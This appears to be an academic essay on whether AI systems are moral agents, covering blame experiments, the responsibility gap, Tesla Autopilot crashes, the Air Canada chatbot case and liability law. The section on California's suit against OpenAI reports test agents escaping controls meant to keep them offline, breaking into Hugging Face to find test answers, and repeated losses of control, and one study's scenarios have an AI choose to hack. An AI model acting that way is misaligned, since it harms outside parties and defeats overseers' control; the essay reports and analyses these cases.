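In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) described AI systems of varying sophistication to participants, who blamed a system more if they thought it had greater cognitive capacities. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine taking a moral problem to a chatbot. Those who thought the chatbot more intelligent also thought it better at telling right from wrong, but were not significantly more likely to think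 it acted on its own intentions. A single survey cannot show what caused what, but this one suggests that people can trust a chatbot's moral advice while still thinking of it as something that follows its programming.

*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of what makes people see moral agency in machines. Human-like behaviour can increase perceived moral agency. The machine's appearance, the way researchers present it, the age and culture of the person judging, and high-stakes settings such as war also matter. Researchers only recently developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency, so the reviewers often had to rely on indirect signs such as blame.

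Tok and colleagues conclude in a review that people credit machines with "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. This is more than weak moral agency, which involves no responsibility. If the review is right, many people disagree with the weak-agency claim, though they do not consider machines full moral agents either.

### Experiments with an ordinary tool

A few experiments include an ordinary machine for comparison. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching that had right of way. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could give a warning by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In some versions the assistant was off. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible for what happened, from −100 to 100.

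When the cars crashed, participants rated the assistant 47 points more responsible if it had been on than if it had been off, and the driver 28 points less responsible. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the assistant 137 points higher if it had been on, and the driver 43 points lower. So people gave the AI much more credit for success than blame for failure. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated.

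The researchers then gave 194 other people the crash story with a warning system that did not use AI. Switching this system on did not make people hold it more responsible. The driver's rating fell by 17 points, but this drop was not statistically significant in the researchers' main model.

These results support the idea that people treat AI differently from ordinary equipment, even when both do the same simple job. But participants also described both devices as tools, so many apparently assigned responsibility to something they considered a tool. When the AI was on and the cars crashed, participants still rated the AI 68 points less responsible than the driver.

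In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 stories in two versions that differed only in what the machine was called. In one, a machine moving a metal rod along a car factory's production line impaled a worker in the shoulder. Some participants read that it was an "autonomous fabrication robot" and others that it was a "fabrication machine". Across the stories, 145 participants blamed the robots more than the machines, but only by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. They blamed the safety manager equally in both versions.

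Brey predicts that people will think less about responsibility if they call artefacts agents. In this experiment, a more agent-like name slightly increased blame for the machine but did not reduce blame for the manager. Brey could answer that one short story is a poor test of a habit of speech that might take years to change how people think.

Dawtry and Callan also describe the closest test of the comparison with a car, a 2016 study in which Li and colleagues compared accidents involving autonomous and manually driven vehicles. People blamed the autonomous vehicle more than the manual one, though less than the manual vehicle's driver. But autonomy increased blame most for the manufacturer and the government, so when nobody was driving, participants mostly looked for other people to blame.

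### A machine, a person and a company

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with AI, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions people nearby became ill, and in others a rainy season prevented this.

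Participants judged the polluting action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. They blamed the employee and the company about equally, and usually blamed the robot somewhat less. In all three cases, their judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

Participants also blamed the robot less when people became ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer had not expected. They suggest that when real harm occurs, people sense that blaming a robot could let the responsible humans escape blame. The experiment did not ask participants about this, so the explanation remains a guess.

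A study by Monroe and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues summarise, compared five agents that broke the same rules. An ordinary human and a cyborg received the most blame, followed by an AI in a human body, an "akratic" (weak-willed) human and an advanced robot. Even the robot's blame was near the middle of the scale. The weak-willed human received nearly as little blame as the robot, which suggests that people reduce blame for lack of self-control as well as for being a machine.

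### How much the machine decides

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied something closer to a language-model agent. In their stories, an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. The researchers varied how much of the plan came from the user, and participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100.

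| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Blame for the AI rose sharply when it chose the method, but rose no further when it also chose the goal, even though choosing the goal involves much more autonomy. The first change is also hard to interpret because the user's request changed too, from ordering a crime in the first story to asking for something innocent in the second. Participants may have blamed the user less because the user had done less wrong, whatever they thought of the AI's autonomy.

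Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, with the AI giving the orders and a human doing the hacking. A human who followed an order to hack received 87 points of blame, while an AI that followed the same order had received 47. People seem to expect refusal more strongly from a human than from a machine. Someone who saw the AI as partly a tool would think roughly the same.

Not every study finds such a difference. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham compared humans and machines in driving, medicine and the military, and found that people blamed whichever had broken a norm, to a similar degree whether it was a human or a machine. Awad and colleagues found that when a human driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the car less, but Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Because these results conflict, it is unwise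 to draw a general rule from any one scenario.

### Whether blame for AI reduces blame for people

Blaming a machine would do practical harm mainly if it led people to blame the humans involved less. In several experiments it did, at least for the user. Participants blamed the driver in Longin and colleagues' crash story less when the AI was on. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, participants gave the user 28 points of blame, compared with 50 from earlier participants who read about a single AI system, even though the user had done exactly the same thing in both stories.

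Adding the developer to the story also reduced the user's blame, but it had little effect on the AI's. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the losses. So people may hold both a machine and its maker responsible, while blaming the person who gave the instruction less.

Evidence about companies is mixed. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo), 180 participants divided responsibility for real-life scandals, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind they saw in the AI, participants assigned about four percentage points more responsibility to the AI and three fewer to the company. But the shares had to add up to 100, so assigning more to the AI meant assigning less to someone else.

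A real jury cannot assign fault to an AI system, because the law does not treat it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors stories about harm involving generative AI, and 36 per cent of the jurors they analysed assigned the AI itself some fault in at least one story. One juror gave the AI most of the blame for deleting a business's data because it had not checked with anyone first. Another also blamed an AI, but less, because teaching it was the company's job, which is similar to Johnson's reasoning.

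The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system could not bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript now disagreed:

| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
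| Second answer, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all the AI's blame to the company. The second kept the other three parties' shares of the blame in roughly the same proportions as before. The third gave the company less blame than before, and the victim more than twice as much.

In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. But this figure includes people like the second juror, who did not change their view of the three parties' relative fault. Without them, the figure was 27 per cent, which is better evidence that blame moves away from companies. Even that may be too high, because people do not always repeat their answers exactly, and the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice.

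These experiments support Johnson's worry more strongly for users than for makers. People who blame AI often blame the user less. They sometimes blame the company less as well, but Li and colleagues found that autonomy made people blame manufacturers more.

### Whether people's judgements are evidence of agency

Such experiments can help predict how jurors, customers and voters will react when AI does harm. They can also show a company that giving its product a name and a personality may lead people to blame the product. They can't establish whether the product deserves that blame. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), an entry for the standard questionnaire on the subject, defines perceived moral agency as something people attribute to a machine "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality".

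"Responsible" is an ordinary word, so ordinary people have some authority over how to use it. If most people used it for anything that causes harm, philosophers who said that cars cannot be responsible would be talking about something else. But the experiments suggest that people use the word much as philosophers do. Stuart and Kneer's participants cared most about what Jarvis knew, and Carro and Lagnado's about who chose to commit the crime. Knowledge and choice are two of the usual conditions of responsibility.

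The participants had no special knowledge of whether a particular machine meets those conditions. They had read a few sentences, some of which simply stated that the robot knew about the pollution. Their answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the conditions. Participants blamed the user much less when the AI was described as two parts, although this description added no information about the user's knowledge or choices.

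Stuart and Kneer propose that people may go wrong by sliding from treating a machine as if it had desires to believing that it has them, and from there to blaming it. Treating it as if it had desires is Dennett's approach, which people use when they suppose that a self-driving car is signalling because it "wants" to change lanes. To see whether people meant such descriptions literally, the researchers let participants choose weaker ones, such as that the robot only had information about the pollution. Participants were largely unwilling to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense.

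This account is plausible, but it assumes that the machines have no real mental states, so it can't be used to prove that they have none. On Dennett's view, people may have made no mistake at the first step, but a machine would need more than beliefs to be blameworthy.

### The view that communities create moral agents

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a fact about the machine that people's judgements could get wrong. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding someone responsible means taking part in practices such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, and that these practices need no outside justification. More recently, Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have argued that a machine's moral standing depends on how people relate to it. Someone could combine these ideas and say that being a moral agent is partly a matter of being treated as one by a community. Communities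 already treat companies this way, so on this view they could begin to include machines, and people's willingness to blame AI would be a sign that they had started.

*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) describes a more practical version, in which some AI systems should count as moral agents because this benefits the people they affect. The people causally accountable for what the AI does would receive the praise or blame, and perhaps rewards or penalties, even for results they did not intend. This version calls AI a moral agent but leaves responsibility with humans, much as Powers and Johnson did with speed bumps. It is stricter than ordinary morality, which usually excuses people for harm they neither intended nor could have foreseen.

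The stronger version has trouble with communities that make mistakes. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. The court treated the sow as a wrongdoer, but it is hard to believe that this made her one. A defender can reply that the court was breaking the rules of its own practice, because people normally stop blaming someone when they learn that the person couldn't understand what they did. This is a good answer, and close to Strawson's own view, but it means that a machine's capacities matter after all, since the practice requires people to ask about them.

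Even if being treated as a moral agent by a community were enough to make something one, a questionnaire rating is only a small part of such treatment. People who hold someone responsible also demand explanations, expect apologies, and decide whether to trust the person again. An experiment on those reactions would have to follow people who worked with the same AI agent for months and find out whether they resented the agent itself when it let them down or just complained to the company.

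## What accidents and court cases show about responsibility

According to the weak-agency claim, only people can be responsible for what an AI does, and sometimes nobody may be. The claim could be correct even if nobody were responsible for most accidents involving AI, but that would be little comfort to anyone hurt in one. Some philosophers expect cases in which nobody is responsible to become common as machines become harder to predict. Accident reports, court rulings and liability laws give some idea of whether these philosophers are right.

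### The responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. If the machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results because they knew what to expect. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is to blame.

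Both rules depend on control. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible, so society bears the cost.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused this, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle had learned on Mars. The general argument is:

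1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it works by, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some of its mistakes are part of how it works and not faults that its maker could have removed.
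4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Matthias calls this the "responsibility gap", and thinks societies need these machines too much to give them up. In one example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs her company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias thinks good average performance does not settle who is responsible for a particular error.

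But Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This is an important concession because it implies a company can be responsible for selling a risky machine even if it can't predict what the machine will do on a given day.

### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, base their reply on this kind of earlier choice. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but most people would still hold the driver responsible, because the driver chose to drive knowing a seizure was possible. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, although the officer did not control the child's aim.

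Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm, and that the knowledge it requires can be general. Nobody can predict when or where a self-driving car will hit a cyclist, but anyone who uses such a car should know that it might. Deborah Johnson similarly described releasing an unpredictable program as risky behaviour.

However, someone who takes a known risk isn't always to blame when things go wrong. A surgeon may recommend an operation that saves most patients but occasionally kills one. If the operation was the right choice and the surgeon performed it well, nobody should blame the surgeon for a death. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because the journey was not worth the danger to other people. A company that runs driverless taxis may be more like the surgeon if its taxis crash less often than human drivers do. It would still owe victims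 an explanation and probably compensation, but some crashes might be nobody's fault.

Lauwaert and Oimann regard the user, such as the occupant of an autonomous car, as the most obvious culprit. Blaming the user makes some sense for an owner who sends the car out, but much less for a passenger in a driverless taxi, who knows little about the software and did not decide to put the taxi on the road.

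They accept that there may be a gap in responsibility if a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Ordinary machines can leave the same gap, for example when a well-made and properly inspected brake fails.

A responsibility gap is also different from a case in which many people are partly responsible and it is hard to say how much each of them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and a badly designed interface. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person even though the machine didn't learn anything, so difficulty in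 finding a culprit is not evidence that a machine is an agent.

### A Tesla and a fire engine

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S ran into the back of a parked fire engine on a motorway in Culver City, California. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the steering and speed. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used data from the car to reconstruct what happened. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) gives this sequence:

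| Time before the crash | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | The driver set the cruising speed to 80 mph |
| Last 3 minutes 41 seconds | The car detected no hands on the wheel and gave no hands-off warning |
| 7 to 4 seconds | The car travelled at 21 mph behind a slowing vehicle |
| 4 to 3 seconds | The vehicle ahead changed lanes, leaving the fire engine directly in front |
| Last 3 seconds | With no vehicle to follow, the car accelerated towards 80 mph |
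| 0.49 seconds | The car detected a stationary object and warned the driver |
| Impact | The car was travelling at 31 mph, and neither the driver nor the automatic emergency brakes had braked |

The driver had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and said he never saw the fire engine. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the journey, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of them. He knew the car did not fully drive itself, but in six months of owning it he had not read the manual, which warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle if the vehicle ahead moved out of the way. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

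Tesla's design made inattention easier. At high speed behind another vehicle, the car displayed a warning after three minutes without hands on the wheel. Between 8 and 25 mph, it waited ten minutes, so the driver got no warning during the last 3 minutes 41 seconds of hands-off driving in slow traffic. The version of Autopilot in use in 2019 waited two minutes at low speed and would probably have warned the driver well before the crash.

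The NTSB had already warned about Tesla's method of checking whether drivers were paying attention. After investigating a 2016 crash in Florida, it concluded that a hand on the wheel was poor evidence of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked six manufacturers to find a better method, and by 2019 all except Tesla had replied.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on the system; an Autopilot design that let him stop paying attention; and his use of the system against the manufacturer's guidance. The software contributed by accelerating and by detecting the fire engine too late, but the NTSB treated this as a product limitation and did not suggest that the software was negligent.

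Barbetta uses the same crash to ask whether the software was an agent, and describes it as "someone else" driving in the man's place. In Barbetta's account, the car heads for the fire engine at 100 km/h with nothing blocking the view. According to the NTSB, the recorded speed was about half that, and another vehicle was ahead until the last few seconds. These details suggest a cruise control that had lost the vehicle it was following, rather than the reckless driver implied by Barbetta's version.

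Barbetta also cites Matthias to argue that it would be wrong to hold a programmer responsible for each choice a neural network makes. That may be true of how the car recognised objects, but people had chosen the rules that mattered most, including the ten-minute limit and the rule that the car should speed up when the road ahead seemed clear. Tesla also knew that the system had trouble with stationary vehicles. So there was no responsibility gap here, even though the software was steering.

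Investigators can sometimes rule out the software as a cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a driver who crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

### A jury divides the blame

The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury had to assign fault for a different Autopilot crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed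 Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation, which totalled about 129 million dollars, was roughly 43 million. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

According to Carscoops, Tesla blamed the driver alone, not Autopilot, and argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In effect, the jury rejected the assumption that if the driver was at fault, the manufacturer was not. Electrek reports that jurors could compare Tesla's marketing of Autopilot with what the system actually did. If marketing leads a driver to trust a machine too much, the company is partly responsible for that trust, whether or not the machine is an agent of any kind.

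In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. If that means three times Tesla's share, the punitive damages would fall from 200 million dollars to about 128 million.

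### A chatbot "responsible for its own actions"

In another case, a company did seem to argue that its software was responsible. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Another page on the website correctly stated that Air Canada did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630 Canadian dollars, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

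In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small-claims Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 for the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission". People often describe Air Canada as having claimed that its chatbot was a separate being, but that was Rivers's interpretation of its argument. Rivers considered the chatbot just part of the website and said it made no difference whether false information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

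This reasoning fits the weak-agency claim, but Air Canada would probably have had to pay even if the chatbot had been a person. Companies are generally liable when employees mislead customers in the course of their work, even though employees are moral agents in the full sense. We therefore can't infer from the order to pay which kind of agent the chatbot was.

The case is also a poor test of Matthias's argument. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody showed that it learned or was hard to predict. It is also easy to foresee that a chatbot might give out a wrong refund policy.

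### California's suit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to a much larger case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. KQED notes that people had instructed the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

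California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

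The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the public shares. It wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up any profits from them, and impose a penalty of 2,500 dollars on each defendant for each violation. The defendants are two OpenAI organisations, and nobody has sued the agents.

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply weakens any argument that there was a responsibility gap, because if every major laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by it.

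Lauwaert and Oimann's standard is met if OpenAI should have known that agents told to hack might attack outsiders, even if nobody there foresaw an attack on this company in this month. The 80 incidents would be good evidence of this if many were similar and happened before July, but much weaker evidence if most came later or were trivial. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

The agents in the attack chose their own target and means, so it is a better test of AI's independence than the Tesla or Air Canada cases. But the more easily agents can escape a test, the more care the people running it should take. The agents' independence may therefore strengthen the case against OpenAI, unless the company can show it had good reason to trust its safeguards.

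### Rules for software and autonomous AI

Legislators have also begun to address the argument that nobody controlled the machine. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still offer evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. It is less clear whether the rule covers California's suit against OpenAI, because the plaintiff is the state itself.

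A driver could not escape liability just by saying that the car did it, and this rule puts the users and makers of AI in a similar position. The rule also fits the philosophical arguments quite well. A machine's acting without human control does not in itself excuse people, but it may mean that they could not have foreseen or prevented the harm, and the rule lets them present evidence of that.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes further by making manufacturers liable without fault. Czyszczoń explains that the Directive also makes it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove what caused the harm when the technology is complex. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

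The Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

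These rules avoid much of Matthias's problem, because they can make a company pay for harm caused by a machine whose actions it couldn't predict. But manufacturers can usually defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so some unforeseeable harm may go uncompensated. The Directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's.

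Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but legal liability of this kind isn't the same as blame. A manufacturer can owe compensation without having done anything wrong, much as a driver's insurer pays for a crash it had no part in.

### Complexity, autonomy and predictability

Moor's four grades do not indicate how carefully people need to supervise a machine. Czyszczoń proposed in 2025 to supplement them with an index based on three factors, each of which corresponds to duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI:

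- **Complexity** corresponds to managing the risks of the system as a whole.
- **Autonomy** corresponds to human oversight.
- **Predictability** corresponds to making the system's decisions possible to interpret and trace.

Czyszczoń does not say how to measure the factors or combine them into a score, and acknowledges that the thresholds still need empirical work. Rough ratings for the four comparison cases might be:

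| Case | Complexity | Autonomy | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Low | Low | High |
| Car with driver assistance | Medium | Medium | Fairly high |
| Driverless taxi | High | High | Medium |
| Language-model agent | High | High | Low |

An ordinary car and a car with driver assistance can have the same grade on Moor's scale, but they differ on this index, and they need different safeguards. The index also distinguishes a driverless taxi, which does one kind of task, from a language-model agent, which may do almost any kind.

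None of the three factors measures an ability to understand moral reasons. A weather system is complex, independent of human control and hard to predict, but it is not a moral agent. Czyszczoń writes that in some situations moral agency is "effectively delegated to the system", but the index supports only the conclusion that people have delegated a task and need to take more care over it.

It also leaves out how much people rely on a machine. Autopilot was fairly predictable in 2018, and its manual described one of the situations where it might fail. The crash happened largely because the driver had come to trust Autopilot. Czyszczoń does emphasise trust and the setting in which people use a system, but within a broader argument about human relationships with AI, not as a fourth factor.

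### Liability without a theory of agency

In all these cases, the machine's driver, its maker or the company that used it had to answer for what it did. The weak-agency claim predicts this, but the cases support it less than they seem to, because courts and legislators assign liability for practical reasons. They want victims to receive compensation and companies to take care, and a chatbot has no money to compensate victims and no interest in avoiding a fine.

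The law has sometimes treated objects as wrongdoers without anyone believing they were moral agents. Until 1846, if an object killed someone, English law required its owner to forfeit it or its value to the Crown, and juries applied this rule to carts and railway engines. In admiralty law, people can still sue a ship. Lawmakers could likewise give AI systems assets of their own and let victims sue them, as List suggests for some high-stakes systems, without deciding whether those systems understand anything.

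Court cases are also a biased sample. People sue when they think they can hold somebody liable, so accidents that were nobody's fault are less likely to reach a court. Responsibility gaps could be fairly common without appearing often in the legal record.

Behdadi and Munthe would see the law's practical approach as an advantage. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), they describe the debate about whether machines are "really" moral agents as conceptually confused and of little practical use, so they would rather ask how far to include machines in practices of responsibility.

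People can adopt some of those practices without the others. They might ask an AI agent to explain what it did, stop trusting it and restrict its future work, but still make its developer pay for the damage. Deciding on each practice separately is more useful for a court or a company than a single verdict on whether the AI is a moral agent, because each practice has its own purpose.

But the machine's capacities still matter. Investigators who ask the agents that broke into Hugging Face why they did it may get useful leads, but they can treat the answers as the agents' reasons only if the reasons given influenced the attack.
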